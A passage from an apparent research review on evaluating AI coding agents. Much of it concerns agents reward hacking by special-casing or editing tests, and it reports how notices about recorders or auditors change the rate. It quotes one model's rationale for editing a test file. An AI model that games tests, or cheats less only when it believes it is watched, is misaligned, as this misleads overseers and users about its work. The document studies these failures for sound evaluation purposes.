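Every sentence removed most of the cheating, and each reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance. When Ghosh repeated the comparison for the recording notice, Sonnet cheated on 24 tasks without the notice and 6 with it. There were too few ordinary tasks to rule out a small loss in honest performance.

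The most effective sentence didn't mention an observer, so the threat of being caught can't fully explain the effect. Perhaps any of these sentences makes the model treat special-casing as forbidden when that was previously unclear to it, but Ghosh's data can't confirm this or rule it out.

A warning might just move the cheating elsewhere. To test this, Ghosh told Sonnet that its session was recorded but gave it an extra tool, falsely described as private and unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and wrote none of those cheats with the extra tool. The experiment was large enough to detect a return to the original rate of cheating but could easily have missed a smaller shift.

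A warning needs to be in place from the start. Half of the 55 cheats came by the agent's fourth turn, and in 16 of them the agent wrote the special case before running any test. It had read the test file and seen what the bad assertion required.

Warnings about an observer had less effect in Ozer and Nti's experiment, which was also registered in advance. They told some agents that a human auditor would review every file change. Across the five models in the registered part, the reduction in cheating wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 97% to 75%, while the rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus barely changed. In a later addition to the study, Kimi K3 dropped from 57 cheats in 60 runs to 26, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time with or without the notice.

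Telling DeepSeek and Qwen about the auditor made them consider the chance of detection far more often, but they still cheated about as much. In one run, Qwen reasoned that a human auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary" and then edited the test file.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's 120 runs, with or without the auditor, which seems to conflict with Ghosh's results. However, Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification and not to touch the tests, whereas Ghosh allowed changes to the tests. Ozer and Nti's tasks were also simpler. The rate of cheating on impossible tasks depends on the instructions and tasks as much as on the model.

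A clear rule reduced cheating more than an auditor did. Ozer and Nti told agents that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it, and that they should leave such a test failing and explain why. No agent cheated in 280 runs with this rule. Without it, five of the seven models had cheated in 88% of the matching runs.

The rule that ended the cheating in Ozer and Nti's tasks described the exact conflict the agent would meet, which someone assigning real work often can't foresee. A more general rule might help less. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In 291 of 681 hacked runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. An agent that regards a shortcut as good work may not see that a general rule about validity applies to it.

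### What reading the logs adds

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should routinely study what agents did as well as whether they passed. An agent may pass by taking a shortcut or fail because the task is broken. Two agents with the same score may also differ in how much damage they would do in real use.

Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents as airline customer-service staff. They examined the logs of 13 models and concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed, for instance because the official answer broke the airline's policy. On the remaining 25 tasks, models solved an average of 40.0% in all five attempts, up from 20.8%.

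This exclusion was also guided by results, because the search began with tasks that almost every agent had failed. The researchers checked each suspect task by hand, which makes the correction more credible. But a search that starts from failures is less likely to find flawed tasks that agents pass for the wrong reason.

Reading the logs also uncovers differences between models that don't show up in their scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often as they did Gemini 2.5 Flash.

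Kirgis and colleagues ask evaluators to decide first what they are looking for, make sure the log is complete, and check the judge's labels against human labels on logs that weren't used to write the judge's instructions. Evaluators should then compare how often the behaviour occurs in passing and failing runs. If agents tamper with tests only in runs that fail anyway, the tampering doesn't inflate the published score, though the agents' users may still want to know about it.

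Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a well-built benchmark needs log checks because nobody can foresee every shortcut, and the temporary test edits in *Truthgate* support them. A harder objection is that the judge needs checking too, and that paying a strong model to read millions of words could use up money better spent on more runs. They answer that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and that a judge has to read each log only a few times. That seems reasonable, but they give no figures for the cost.

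Reading logs one at a time also misses failures that become visible only when several logs are read together. Stein, Brown and colleagues built a system called Meerkat to search large collections of logs for such failures. An agent that calls a failing test flaky may be right. But if it does so in 50 runs, about a different test each time, and those tests never fail for anyone else, flakiness is an unlikely explanation.

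### What a false alarm costs

When cheating is rare, even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs and a judge catches all 10. If the judge also flags 2.5% of the honest runs, as Ghosh's judge did, it adds about 25 false flags, so only 10 of the 35 flags are real. At the 0.2% cheating rate CAISI found in its past logs, only 2 of 27 flags would be real.

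An evaluator who gave every flagged run a zero would therefore lower an honest agent's score by up to 2.5 percentage points, which can be enough to change its ranking. In training, the same mistake would penalize good work, and training against a detector can also teach a model to hide its cheating.

Alternatively, people can read the flagged runs, but this takes time and doesn't always settle the matter. A first pass in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* flagged 15 final messages that seemed to claim more than the agent had done. The researcher overturned two of these flags, one of them on a second reading after initially confirming it.

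Cheap automated searches can make review by a language model more efficient. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which a program searches each submission for suspicious patterns and passes them to Claude Sonnet 5. The model is instructed to expect most of these signals to be false alarms and to cite concrete evidence, such as a particular file or command. Sending only flagged runs to the model would cost less, but any cheating the program missed would then go undetected.

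Some alarms result from a flawed task. Three of the five honest runs that Ghosh's judge flagged came from an ordinary task whose test contradicted the task's description. The agents had fitted their code to the test, as they did on the impossible tasks. The test needed to be corrected or removed.

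## When may a failing case be excluded, and does fixing the rule in advance help?

Excluding a failing case is fair if correct code could fail it too. An evaluator learns nothing about the agent's work from such a failure, and counting it makes the score less accurate. But an agent, or a developer who wants a better score, can claim that any failing case is faulty, so someone has to check the claim.

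### Tests that correct code can fail

Flaky tests are the easiest to find, because an evaluator can run the suite repeatedly on code that works. A test that fails at random in one run out of ten has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of failing at least once in 20 runs. The evaluator should do these runs before any agent starts. Rerunning only the tests that an agent has failed, and accepting any pass, hides real bugs. If a timing error in an agent's code makes a sound test fail half the time, allowing up to two reruns after a failure raises the code's chance of passing from 50% to 87.5%.

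Flaky tests do more harm when a benchmark lists its graded tests carelessly. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified. In 16 of the tasks they discarded, the list of graded tests named a whole file, so a flaky or unrelated failure anywhere in that file would fail a correct solution.

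Other tests fail correct code every time. In one Pro task, the instructions describe a function that accepts one element of a web page, but the test gives it the whole document. ImpossibleBench introduces this kind of contradiction on purpose, but here it was unintentional.

A test can also accept only one of several correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails before any test runs. In another task, the tests check fixes for three bugs that the original programmers fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them.

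A test can fairly check some requirements that the specification doesn't state, since a careful programmer can infer a good deal from the existing code. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) counts a test as overspecified if some competent developers who know the project and have read the specification, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix, could reasonably write a correct fix that fails it. One task in Verified concerns a date field that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", so a fix that returns whatever the user entered fails, even though it stops the crash and matches how the field already handles other invalid dates.

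### How many benchmark tasks are faulty?

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. In February 2026 it published a second review of 138 of those 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks: 35.5% had overly strict tests, and 18.8% had tests for features the task description didn't mention. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

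Five months later OpenAI retracted that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that picked out 286 suspect tasks in Pro. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed these tasks and judged 200 broken. Experienced engineers reviewed them separately and judged 249 broken.

Aggarwal and Hu had two language models from different developers judge whether each task was overspecified, using only its specification and tests. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models did. On tasks already classified by people or earlier results, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The sound ones all came from Verified, so the false-alarm rate on Pro is unknown.

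| Benchmark | Tasks checked | Who judged them | Share found faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% |
| Verified | All 500 | Two language models | 23% (overspecified tests only) |
| Pro | All 731, after a filter | AI agents and a researcher | 27.4% |
| Pro | All 731, after a filter | Five engineers per suspect task | 34.1% |
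| Pro | All 731 | Two language models | 35% (overspecified tests only) |
| Pro | All 731 | AI audits and 23 engineers | 66% repaired or removed |

The last row comes from Dan and colleagues and isn't comparable with the others. They repaired or removed 480 tasks, and in 223 of these they changed only the grading files, for example so that a script ran the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests.

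The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified. The audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark, which now looks too low.

### Checking only the failures

People tend to look for faulty tasks among the failures first, which inflates the score even if every fault they find is real. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. The evaluator checks the 40 failures, finds 10 faulty tasks and removes them. An equally careful check of the 60 passes would have found 15 tasks with tests so weak that wrong code could pass.

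| What the evaluator checks | Tasks removed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| The failures | 10 failures | 60 of 90 (66.7%) |
| The failures and the passes | 10 failures and 15 passes | 45 of 75 (60%) |

The score returns to exactly 60% only because of the numbers chosen. With 5 weak tasks among the passes it would be 64.7%, and with 25 it would be 53.8%. An evaluator who has checked only the failures can't know which of these is closest.

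The 30 best submissions to Verified solved, on average, 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged and 88% of the others. Deleting the flagged tasks would therefore raise the average score from about 75% to 88%. Aggarwal and Hu took the more careful approach of having a language model loosen the overspecified tests and then regrading 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% now passed. Counting these as correct would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each submission's total, or as much as 12 percentage points.

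Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, instead audited solutions that had passed. They wrote stronger tests, partly by producing plausible but wrong solutions and finding tests that reject them. Of 11,041 solutions from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 failed the new ones. Agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the code had to send a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so it accepted 25 solutions that would fail if the password were a number.

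Both audits probably overstate their findings. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions also passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the solutions they inspected fixed the reported problem but missed a closely related one, so loosening sound tests had let wrong code through. Yu and colleagues had the opposite difficulty. Before their main evaluation, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the original fix, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). They revised or removed those tests, but some of the remaining ones may still reject correct code.

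One audit's figure can't be subtracted from the other's, because the audits treat the same tasks differently. They do show that faults that lower scores and faults that raise them are both large enough to change a leaderboard. Read alone, the first audit would suggest that agents are much better than their scores, and the second that they are much worse.

An evaluator can avoid some of this bias by choosing tasks at random. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task asks for a way to register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. Reviewers may also need prompting to look for this fault. In OpenAI's audit of Pro, the engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the AI-assisted review did so in only 4.1%.

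One-sided checks can deflate scores too. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed only solutions that had passed the automatic tests. METR assumed that they would have rejected every solution that failed. It called this assumption fairly reasonable, but the audit by Aggarwal and Hu suggests that the agents lost credit for a noticeable number of good solutions as a result.

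### Repairing a case instead of removing it

Repairing a faulty task, unlike removing it, keeps the number of tasks the same. Dan and colleagues preferred to repair the instructions. If the tests checked a behaviour that the instructions left out, an engineer added a sentence stating the behaviour without explaining how to implement it. The repair counted only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then wrote a passing solution from the new instructions alone.

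This worked for 119 tasks with an unstated requirement, and the team discarded another 22. They usually discarded a task if the fault was in the tests themselves. They discarded 33 because the tests were too weak or checked incidental details, and the engineers didn't write new ones. They argue that rewriting a test to suit the instructions changes what the benchmark measures. Wrong solutions passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests, which supports this argument.

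Attempts to repair a task often fail. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an attempt to repair tasks in SWE-Gym, a training collection, by adding the missing requirement to the instructions. Each repair had to pass a repeat of the original audit, and two language models had to agree that it didn't give away the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempts met both conditions.

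In ordinary work, an agent can do the equivalent of a repair by reporting that a test and the specification disagree and asking which is right. If the test is wrong, the owner corrects it, and it still counts toward the result.

### Who should decide?

An agent is often the first to notice a faulty test, so it should be able to propose an exclusion and give a reason, but not to carry one out. Even auditors with no stake in the score make many mistakes. Dan and colleagues had AI audits flag 200 tasks, then asked engineers to rule on each claim and cite the line that supported their ruling. The engineers rejected the claim in 45 of the tasks.

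The person or model that rules on a proposal to exclude a case should not be told whether the agent passed it, for the same reason that Fergusson and colleagues want a blinded committee to rule on ineligible patients. In the SWE-Gym audit, the models that judged each test were given its code, the original fix and the surrounding project, but not how often agents solved the task. The audit confirmed that a test was too strict only after an agent had written and run a different correct fix and the test had rejected it.

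Even if the results are hidden, a reviewer who sees only the proposed exclusions can guess that every case failed, because an agent has no reason to challenge a test it has passed. The reviewer can judge each case fairly and still produce the inflated 66.7% in the example above, since only failing cases come up for exclusion. So the reviewer needs to see the whole case list, or at least the proposed cases mixed with a similar number of passing ones, without being told which is which.

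Results can still help find faults. Dan and colleagues had strong agents attempt every task and examined the failures, which revealed 39 faulty tasks that reading the instructions and tests had missed. The danger comes from examining a case only if it failed.

An exclusion should apply to every agent in the comparison, including those that passed the case. Agents can pass a faulty test for bad reasons. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. If an evaluator dropped that task only for the agents that failed it, GPT-5.2 would still get credit for remembering the parameter.

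Finally, the evaluator should publish the score on the full list beside the score after exclusions, so that a reader who distrusts the reviewer can use the full-list score. In the suite of 200 tests, for example, 170 pass and 30 fail. The agent proposes to drop all 30 failures, and the reviewer accepts 12. A blind review of the whole suite also finds that 10 of the passing tests check nothing useful. The evaluator would then report both 170 of 200 (85%) and 160 of 178 (89.9%), with a reason for each of the 22 exclusions.

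The main objection to all this is the time it takes. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours, and a small project has nobody to spare. The language-model judges that Aggarwal and Hu used need only one request to each model per task, and they make few mistakes on clear cases. Their accuracy on borderline cases is unknown, so a project that relies on them should keep the full-list score as its headline figure.

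### What does fixing the rule in advance prevent?

The procedure still lets someone change the exclusion rule after seeing its effect on the score. Pre-registration is meant to prevent this.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) is the best-known demonstration of the problem. It simulated experiments in which nothing had any effect, so only 5% should have produced a significant result. When the simulated researcher could drop one of three experimental conditions after seeing the data, the rate of false findings rose to 12.6%. When the researcher could also choose between two outcome measures, add more participants and adjust for sex, the rate reached 60.7%. None of these ordinary choices is fraudulent, and a published paper would show only the last one the researcher tried.

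Registering the rule works only if researchers keep to it or say when they don't. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) compared 27 pre-registered psychology studies with their plans. Only two followed the plan completely, and nine departed from it without disclosing any of the changes. Exclusion criteria, sample size and statistical analysis were among the things researchers changed most often. Outsiders could discover these changes because the plans were public.

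Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI need registration even more, because they offer more choices and each attempt costs almost nothing. Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The experiment crossed nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a neutral value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and a choice of whether to exclude outliers:

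9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions

The results ranged from below zero to above 1, on a scale where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could pick a defensible version and report that models anchor like people, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the opposite. They could even pick three models that agree and present the agreement as a check on the finding.

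Under Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers must record the exact model version, the full wording of the prompts, the number of retries and the rule for excluding malformed or refused answers. They must also state which comparison is the main one. If they plan to test several models or prompts, they must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. A rule may depend on early results if the plan specifies how. For example, researchers can plan to make the questions harder if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%.

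Horton and colleagues, economists who experiment with language models, wrote in 2023 that they saw little benefit in registering an experiment in advance when it takes half a minute and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that the expense of recruiting people used to discourage researchers from searching for a good result, so something else must now discourage them.

But registration is also weaker when experiments are this cheap, because a researcher can try a hundred versions in an afternoon, register the one that worked, and then run it again as if for the first time. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. This helps only if the researcher answers honestly, and lying carries little risk because nobody else sees the earlier attempts.

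### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

A clinical trial is hard to rehearse because the patients haven't been treated when researchers register it, but researchers can run an analysis on an existing language model as often as they like before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the analysis before the model it will be tested on is released. Researchers develop their method on current models and register it with a precise description of which future models would qualify. They then run the registered analysis on the first qualifying model released.

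Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 had been written by AI, which was presumably none. For the second, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said on which day the person ate less, and it should have chosen the later day about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful "hack" if it put the AI share at 3% or more, or the later day's share at 53% or more.

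Most hacks failed on the next model, including 17 of 23 on the peer reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%). The team also registered its own study before the next model was released. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one, Grok 4.20. Even when a researcher deliberately registered the most promising hack, it failed at least 60% of the time. The method didn't noticeably reduce the chance of detecting a real effect, and the average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

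The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that guessed at random would choose the later day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Such a lucky result would fail to recur about 69% of the time, which is close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues observed. Registration is useful for ruling out lucky results, but fresh diaries might have done so just as well as a fresh model. The peer reviews are better evidence that a trick tuned to one model often fails on another, though with only 23 cases the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 88%.

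An evaluator could do the same with a list of excluded benchmark tasks, publishing it and then applying it to the next model released. Nobody could then tailor the list to that model's failures. However, models tend to fail the same tasks. When Dan and colleagues ran three models with three different harnesses, the task explained 32% of the variation in success and the model only 2.7%. A list based on the failures of today's models would therefore probably remove many of the next model's failures too. Publishing the list in advance doesn't correct the bias from auditing only failures, so the evaluator needs to audit passes as well before publishing it.

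### A frozen rule in use

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, had to make several exclusions in the middle of a study. They were testing whether an agent became more reliable when given brief instructions at moments when earlier agents had gone wrong. Their main experiment used 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. They ran each task twice under each of five conditions, for 300 runs in total. Before the first run, they fixed the tasks, the order of the runs and the text of the instructions.

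During the second round, the model provider's usage limits cut off many runs before the agent had a fair chance. Before repeating any runs, Agarwal and Jain decided to keep every original run that had been fair and to replace each of the others with its first fair repeat. This ruled out repeating a run until it passed. When the provider's connection failed repeatedly on one task, they counted a failure, as the rule required.

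They wrote this rule after the trouble had started, so it falls short of full pre-registration. Still, they couldn't have chosen it to suit the replacement results, which didn't exist yet. The rule also affected the conditions unevenly. The condition without extra instructions kept 25 of its 30 original second-round runs, while the other four used only repeats. Agarwal and Jain acknowledge that they can't rule out that the provider changed the model between the original runs and the repeats, which would make the comparison less reliable.

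They also dropped two of the benchmark's 89 tasks, for every model and condition, because the agent couldn't be installed on them. A smaller experiment had already included both tasks, so they reported its results with and without them. With the two tasks, the instructions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's passes from 7 of 21 to 19 of 21, a gain of 57 percentage points. Without the two tasks, passes rose from 4 of 15 to 13 of 15, a gain of 60 points, so the exclusion made little difference.

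Because Agarwal and Jain fixed their main comparison in advance, their main result was not statistically significant. They had chosen to compare their instructions with generic advice given at the same moments. On the 14 relevant tasks, the success rate was 61% with their instructions and 36% with the generic advice (p = 0.061). A comparison with no advice showed a smaller difference, but its p-value was 0.032, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Agarwal and Jain founded the company that develops the software, and they could easily have led with the second comparison if they hadn't committed to the first.

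## How should an evaluation count runs that crash, time out, refuse or cheat?

Even if an evaluator sets the task list in advance and repairs the faulty tasks, the published score can still be misleading, because runs can go wrong too. The network drops, the time limit passes, the provider blocks a request, or the agent tampers with the tests. Each of these runs has to count as a pass, as a failure or not at all. Often a few lines of code in the harness determine which, and readers can't tell from the published score how the runs were counted.

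### How evaluation software treats failed runs now

Masters and colleagues found no repository that reports failed, errored or skipped runs beside its headline score. They also read the code of 50 repositories as it stood in April 2026 and graded how badly each one handles these runs. They gave 51 grades because one repository treats two sets of questions differently. In 11 cases, a serious failure silently changes the headline score. In 31, the code drops failures and shows no count of them. In the other 9, it logs failures somewhere, but not beside the score.

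AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, calculates accuracy only over runs that ended without an error. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, logs a crash, moves on to the next task and averages the scores of the tasks that didn't crash. In MT-Bench, a language model rates chatbots' answers. If the software can't read a rating, it records −1 and then leaves every −1 out of the average. A system that triggers more errors is therefore scored on fewer cases, and the average doesn't show this.

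But the figure of 31 overstates how often software excludes failures, because it includes the benchmark program of aider, a coding assistant. That program keeps a crashed run in the denominator and gives it no credit, which may be harsh on the agent but can't inflate the score. Its flaw is that it doesn't report how many failures were crashes. Masters and colleagues also chose well-known repositories by category, so their shares don't describe all evaluation software. Reading code shows how a program would treat a failed run, but not how many of the runs behind published scores failed.

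The gap between two agents' scores can depend on whether missing patches count as failures. For example, two public submissions to SWE-bench Verified used the same version of GPT-4o in different harnesses. SWE-agent produced no patch on 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless produced none on 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing patches count as failures. Its lead shrinks to 13.3 points if only submitted patches count, because this excludes more of SWE-agent's failures.

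The largest change that Masters and colleagues obtained by altering only the reporting rule was 20.9 points. It came from changing the definition of a pass, not from dropping runs, on MLE-bench, which enters agents in past machine-learning competitions. The same archived entries score 34.2% if a pass means beating the median competitor and 13.3% if it means winning a gold medal. The 2.3-point change on SWE-bench Verified is the better guide to the effect of dropping runs, though a harness that crashes more often could produce a larger shift.

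Masters and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a "rollout card" with their scores. The card preserves the record of every run, including failed ones, and lists each rule that turned the records into a score. Each rule comes with a "drops manifest", which lists the parts of the records that the rule used, the runs it filtered out and the information it lost. A reader who disagrees with a rule can apply another one to the same records without paying for new runs. As Masters and colleagues acknowledge, a card can't stop selective reporting, since an evaluator who withholds a bad batch of runs won't publish a card for it.

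### One hundred tasks, six ways to count

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent once on each of 100 tasks. The agent passes 60 honestly and fails 25. Infrastructure faults stop 5 runs, and the time limit stops 6. The agent refuses 2 tasks and passes the other 2 by tampering with the tests.

| How the evaluator counts | Passes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drops every unfinished run and accepts the tampering | 62 of 87 | 71.3% |
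| Drops every unfinished run and counts tampering as failure | 60 of 87 | 69.0% |
| Drops only the infrastructure faults | 60 of 95 | 63.2% |
| Keeps every run and accepts the tampering | 62 of 100 | 62% |
| Keeps every run and counts only honest passes | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Treats the infrastructure faults as unknown | 60 to 65 of 100 | 60% to 65% |

The highest score is more than 11 points above the lowest, mostly because it leaves the 13 unfinished runs out of the denominator. With those runs excluded, accepting the two tampered passes adds only 2.3 points.

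Dropping the unfinished runs would be harmless if the agent would have passed about 69% of them, the same rate as for the runs it finished. This is unlikely for the timeouts, because agents tend to run long when a task is going badly. Masters and colleagues re-analysed public records of systems in which several agents work together, and found that the median failed run used 78,523 tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), compared with 11,586 for the median successful run. A limit between those figures would mostly stop runs that were going to fail. Dropping them would then make the agent look better than it is, just as counting only the patients who completed the course made the useless pill look effective.

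An infrastructure fault depends less on how well the agent was doing. Dropping the five faults assumes that the agent would have passed 63.2% of those tasks too, which is plausible but unproven. The range from 60% to 65% avoids this assumption because it covers every outcome from five failures to five passes. Even these faults may not be random, because a longer run is more likely to encounter a network outage. If the agent crashed the machine by filling its memory, the crash should count as a failure.

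### Does the score describe a user's experience or the model's ability?

In a clinical trial, statisticians would call each of these problems an intercurrent event and choose one of five strategies for handling it. Those strategies also suit agent runs fairly well. The right one depends on whether readers want to know what a user would get from the agent or what the underlying model can do.

| Event | To learn what a user gets | To learn what the model can do |
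| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure fault | Count a failure if users would meet the same fault (composite) | Rerun the task (hypothetical) |
| Timeout | Count a failure (composite), or grade the unfinished work (while on treatment) | Rerun with a longer limit (hypothetical) |
| Refusal | Count a failure (composite) | Rerun without the provider's filter (hypothetical), or cover only tasks the agent accepts (principal stratum) |
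| Pass by tampering | Count a failure (composite) | Close the loophole and rerun (hypothetical) |

Refusals and test tampering are both failures for the user, because a refusal leaves them without working code and tampering usually does too. Infrastructure faults are harder to classify. A score meant for a provider's customers should include outages of its service, since customers lose their work too, but not a full disk on the evaluator's machine, which wouldn't affect them.

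The hypothetical strategy is much stronger in agent evaluation than in medicine. Statisticians have to estimate how a patient would have fared because the patient can't restart the trial, but an evaluator can restore the task and run the agent again. If 3 of the 5 faulty runs pass on the second attempt, the score is 63 of 100, and no missing results have to be estimated.

Rerunning tasks without a provider's filter is harder to arrange because it generally requires the provider's help. For one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version (METR, 2026), presumably one with some safeguards removed.

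The principal stratum strategy scores an agent only on tasks it is willing to attempt. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, has a score of this kind that divides correct answers by questions attempted. This score helps a reader judge how far to trust the model when it answers, but a model that answers only 10 questions out of 100 and gets 9 right scores 90%. Masters and colleagues found that the software also counts responses it can't parse as "not attempted", so the denominator excludes garbled output as well as honest abstentions.

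That leaves treatment policy, the strategy closest to intention-to-treat. It would accept the final test result whatever happened during the run, so it would count 62 passes out of 100, including those obtained by tampering. Keeping every run in the denominator doesn't remove false passes from the numerator, so an evaluator also has to say which passes are genuine.

A time or cost limit can decide which agent comes first. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 48 tasks. In most of the tasks, the agent starts from published research code with the paper's main contribution deleted and has to write a replacement that beats the original. They estimated each agent's ability at many spending limits rather than one, and counted a run still going at the limit as having no final submission. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest limits, though that depends on how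 they priced its tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 led at the largest.

### Published rules disagree

The provider refused two of Gemini 4 Argon's runs on FrontierCS 2 before the agent had made a final submission. Mang and colleagues count both as failures, like every other run without a passing final submission. Each agent attempted each task once, and Gemini 4 Argon passed fewer than half, so leaving out the two refusals would have raised its pass rate by at most about two percentage points. Counting the refusals as failures is right for someone choosing an agent. But the resulting pass rate understates the model's ability if it could have done either task, and the refused runs don't show whether it could.

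Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) never enter a missing score as zero in *Async-RBench*, a benchmark for agents that hand parts of a task to other agents and keep working while they wait. They plan 600 runs for each agent under each of two ways of delivering the results. If a documented infrastructure fault makes a run impossible to score, they replace it with a new run using the same task, model and settings. If a total is incomplete, they report how many tasks and runs it includes.

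Zeng and colleagues don't extend this leniency to the agent's own failures. They never rerun an agent because it scored low, and they never pick the best of several valid attempts. If an agent exhausts its budget, they grade the work as it stands, so it can still earn credit. FrontierCS 2 is stricter because it requires the agent to name one submission as final. The evaluators won't choose the agent's best earlier patch instead, and a run with no saved final submission scores zero.

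An evaluator can reasonably grade whatever files an unfinished run leaves behind or require a final submission, but the choice can change the result. Suppose an agent writes a correct patch after an hour, keeps polishing it and runs out of time without submitting it as final. The patch could pass under the first rule but would fail under the second. The first rule suits users who can open the folder and use the patch themselves, while the second suits users who need the agent to stop when the work is done.

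Rerunning attempts that should count as failures can inflate a score as much as dropping them. An agent that passes 60% of its attempts would pass 84% of tasks if the evaluator gave it a second try after every failure (1 − 0.4²). To prevent this, *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), a set of electrical engineering tasks, allows retries only after infrastructure problems, such as a dropped connection or an exhausted usage quota. If the infrastructure worked, a poor, missing or wrongly formatted answer still counts as a failure. The benchmark's records give the number of attempts and the reason each earlier one failed, and its reports give results with and without the retries.

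Comparing scores with and without retries is useful because the score without retries includes the effect of the provider's outages, which its customers may also experience, while the score with retries comes closer to measuring the agent. Trashchenkov's rule still depends on classifying each error correctly. Outages and refusals can both appear to the harness as failed requests, and if it mistakes a refusal for an outage, it may keep retrying until the provider lets one request through.

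Some infrastructure faults also look like ordinary failures. Zeng and colleagues had people check 405 randomly chosen runs, and the automatic grading matched their judgments on 96.6% of the items. Every disagreement came from an infrastructure fault. They then searched all the runs for similar faults, fixed the environment and repeated every affected run. Searching only the failures would have taken less work, but it would have given the agents second chances without checking any of their passes.

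### A study that counts its exclusions

In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) come closest to the accounting that trials require. They work for Wajo AI and tested its personal assistant, Fo, against other systems on simulated errands such as ordering goods and booking appointments. They ran each configuration three times on each of 294 tasks, for a total of 882 runs. A company testing its own product has a reason to exclude runs that went badly, so the counts deserve attention.

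| Configuration | Reruns after a change of host | Runs with inconclusive grading | Runs excluded for simulated-user errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fo | 0 | 23 | 3 |
| Fo without guardrails | 0 | 19 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 26 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 53 | 22 | 7 |
| OpenClaw | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Olieslagers and colleagues wanted one host to serve GLM 5.3 Flash throughout, but several companies' servers could host it, so they repeated the 53 runs that another host had partly served. Two language-model graders disagreed on most of the inconclusive runs. Those runs never count as passes, but they are normally excluded from the denominator too.

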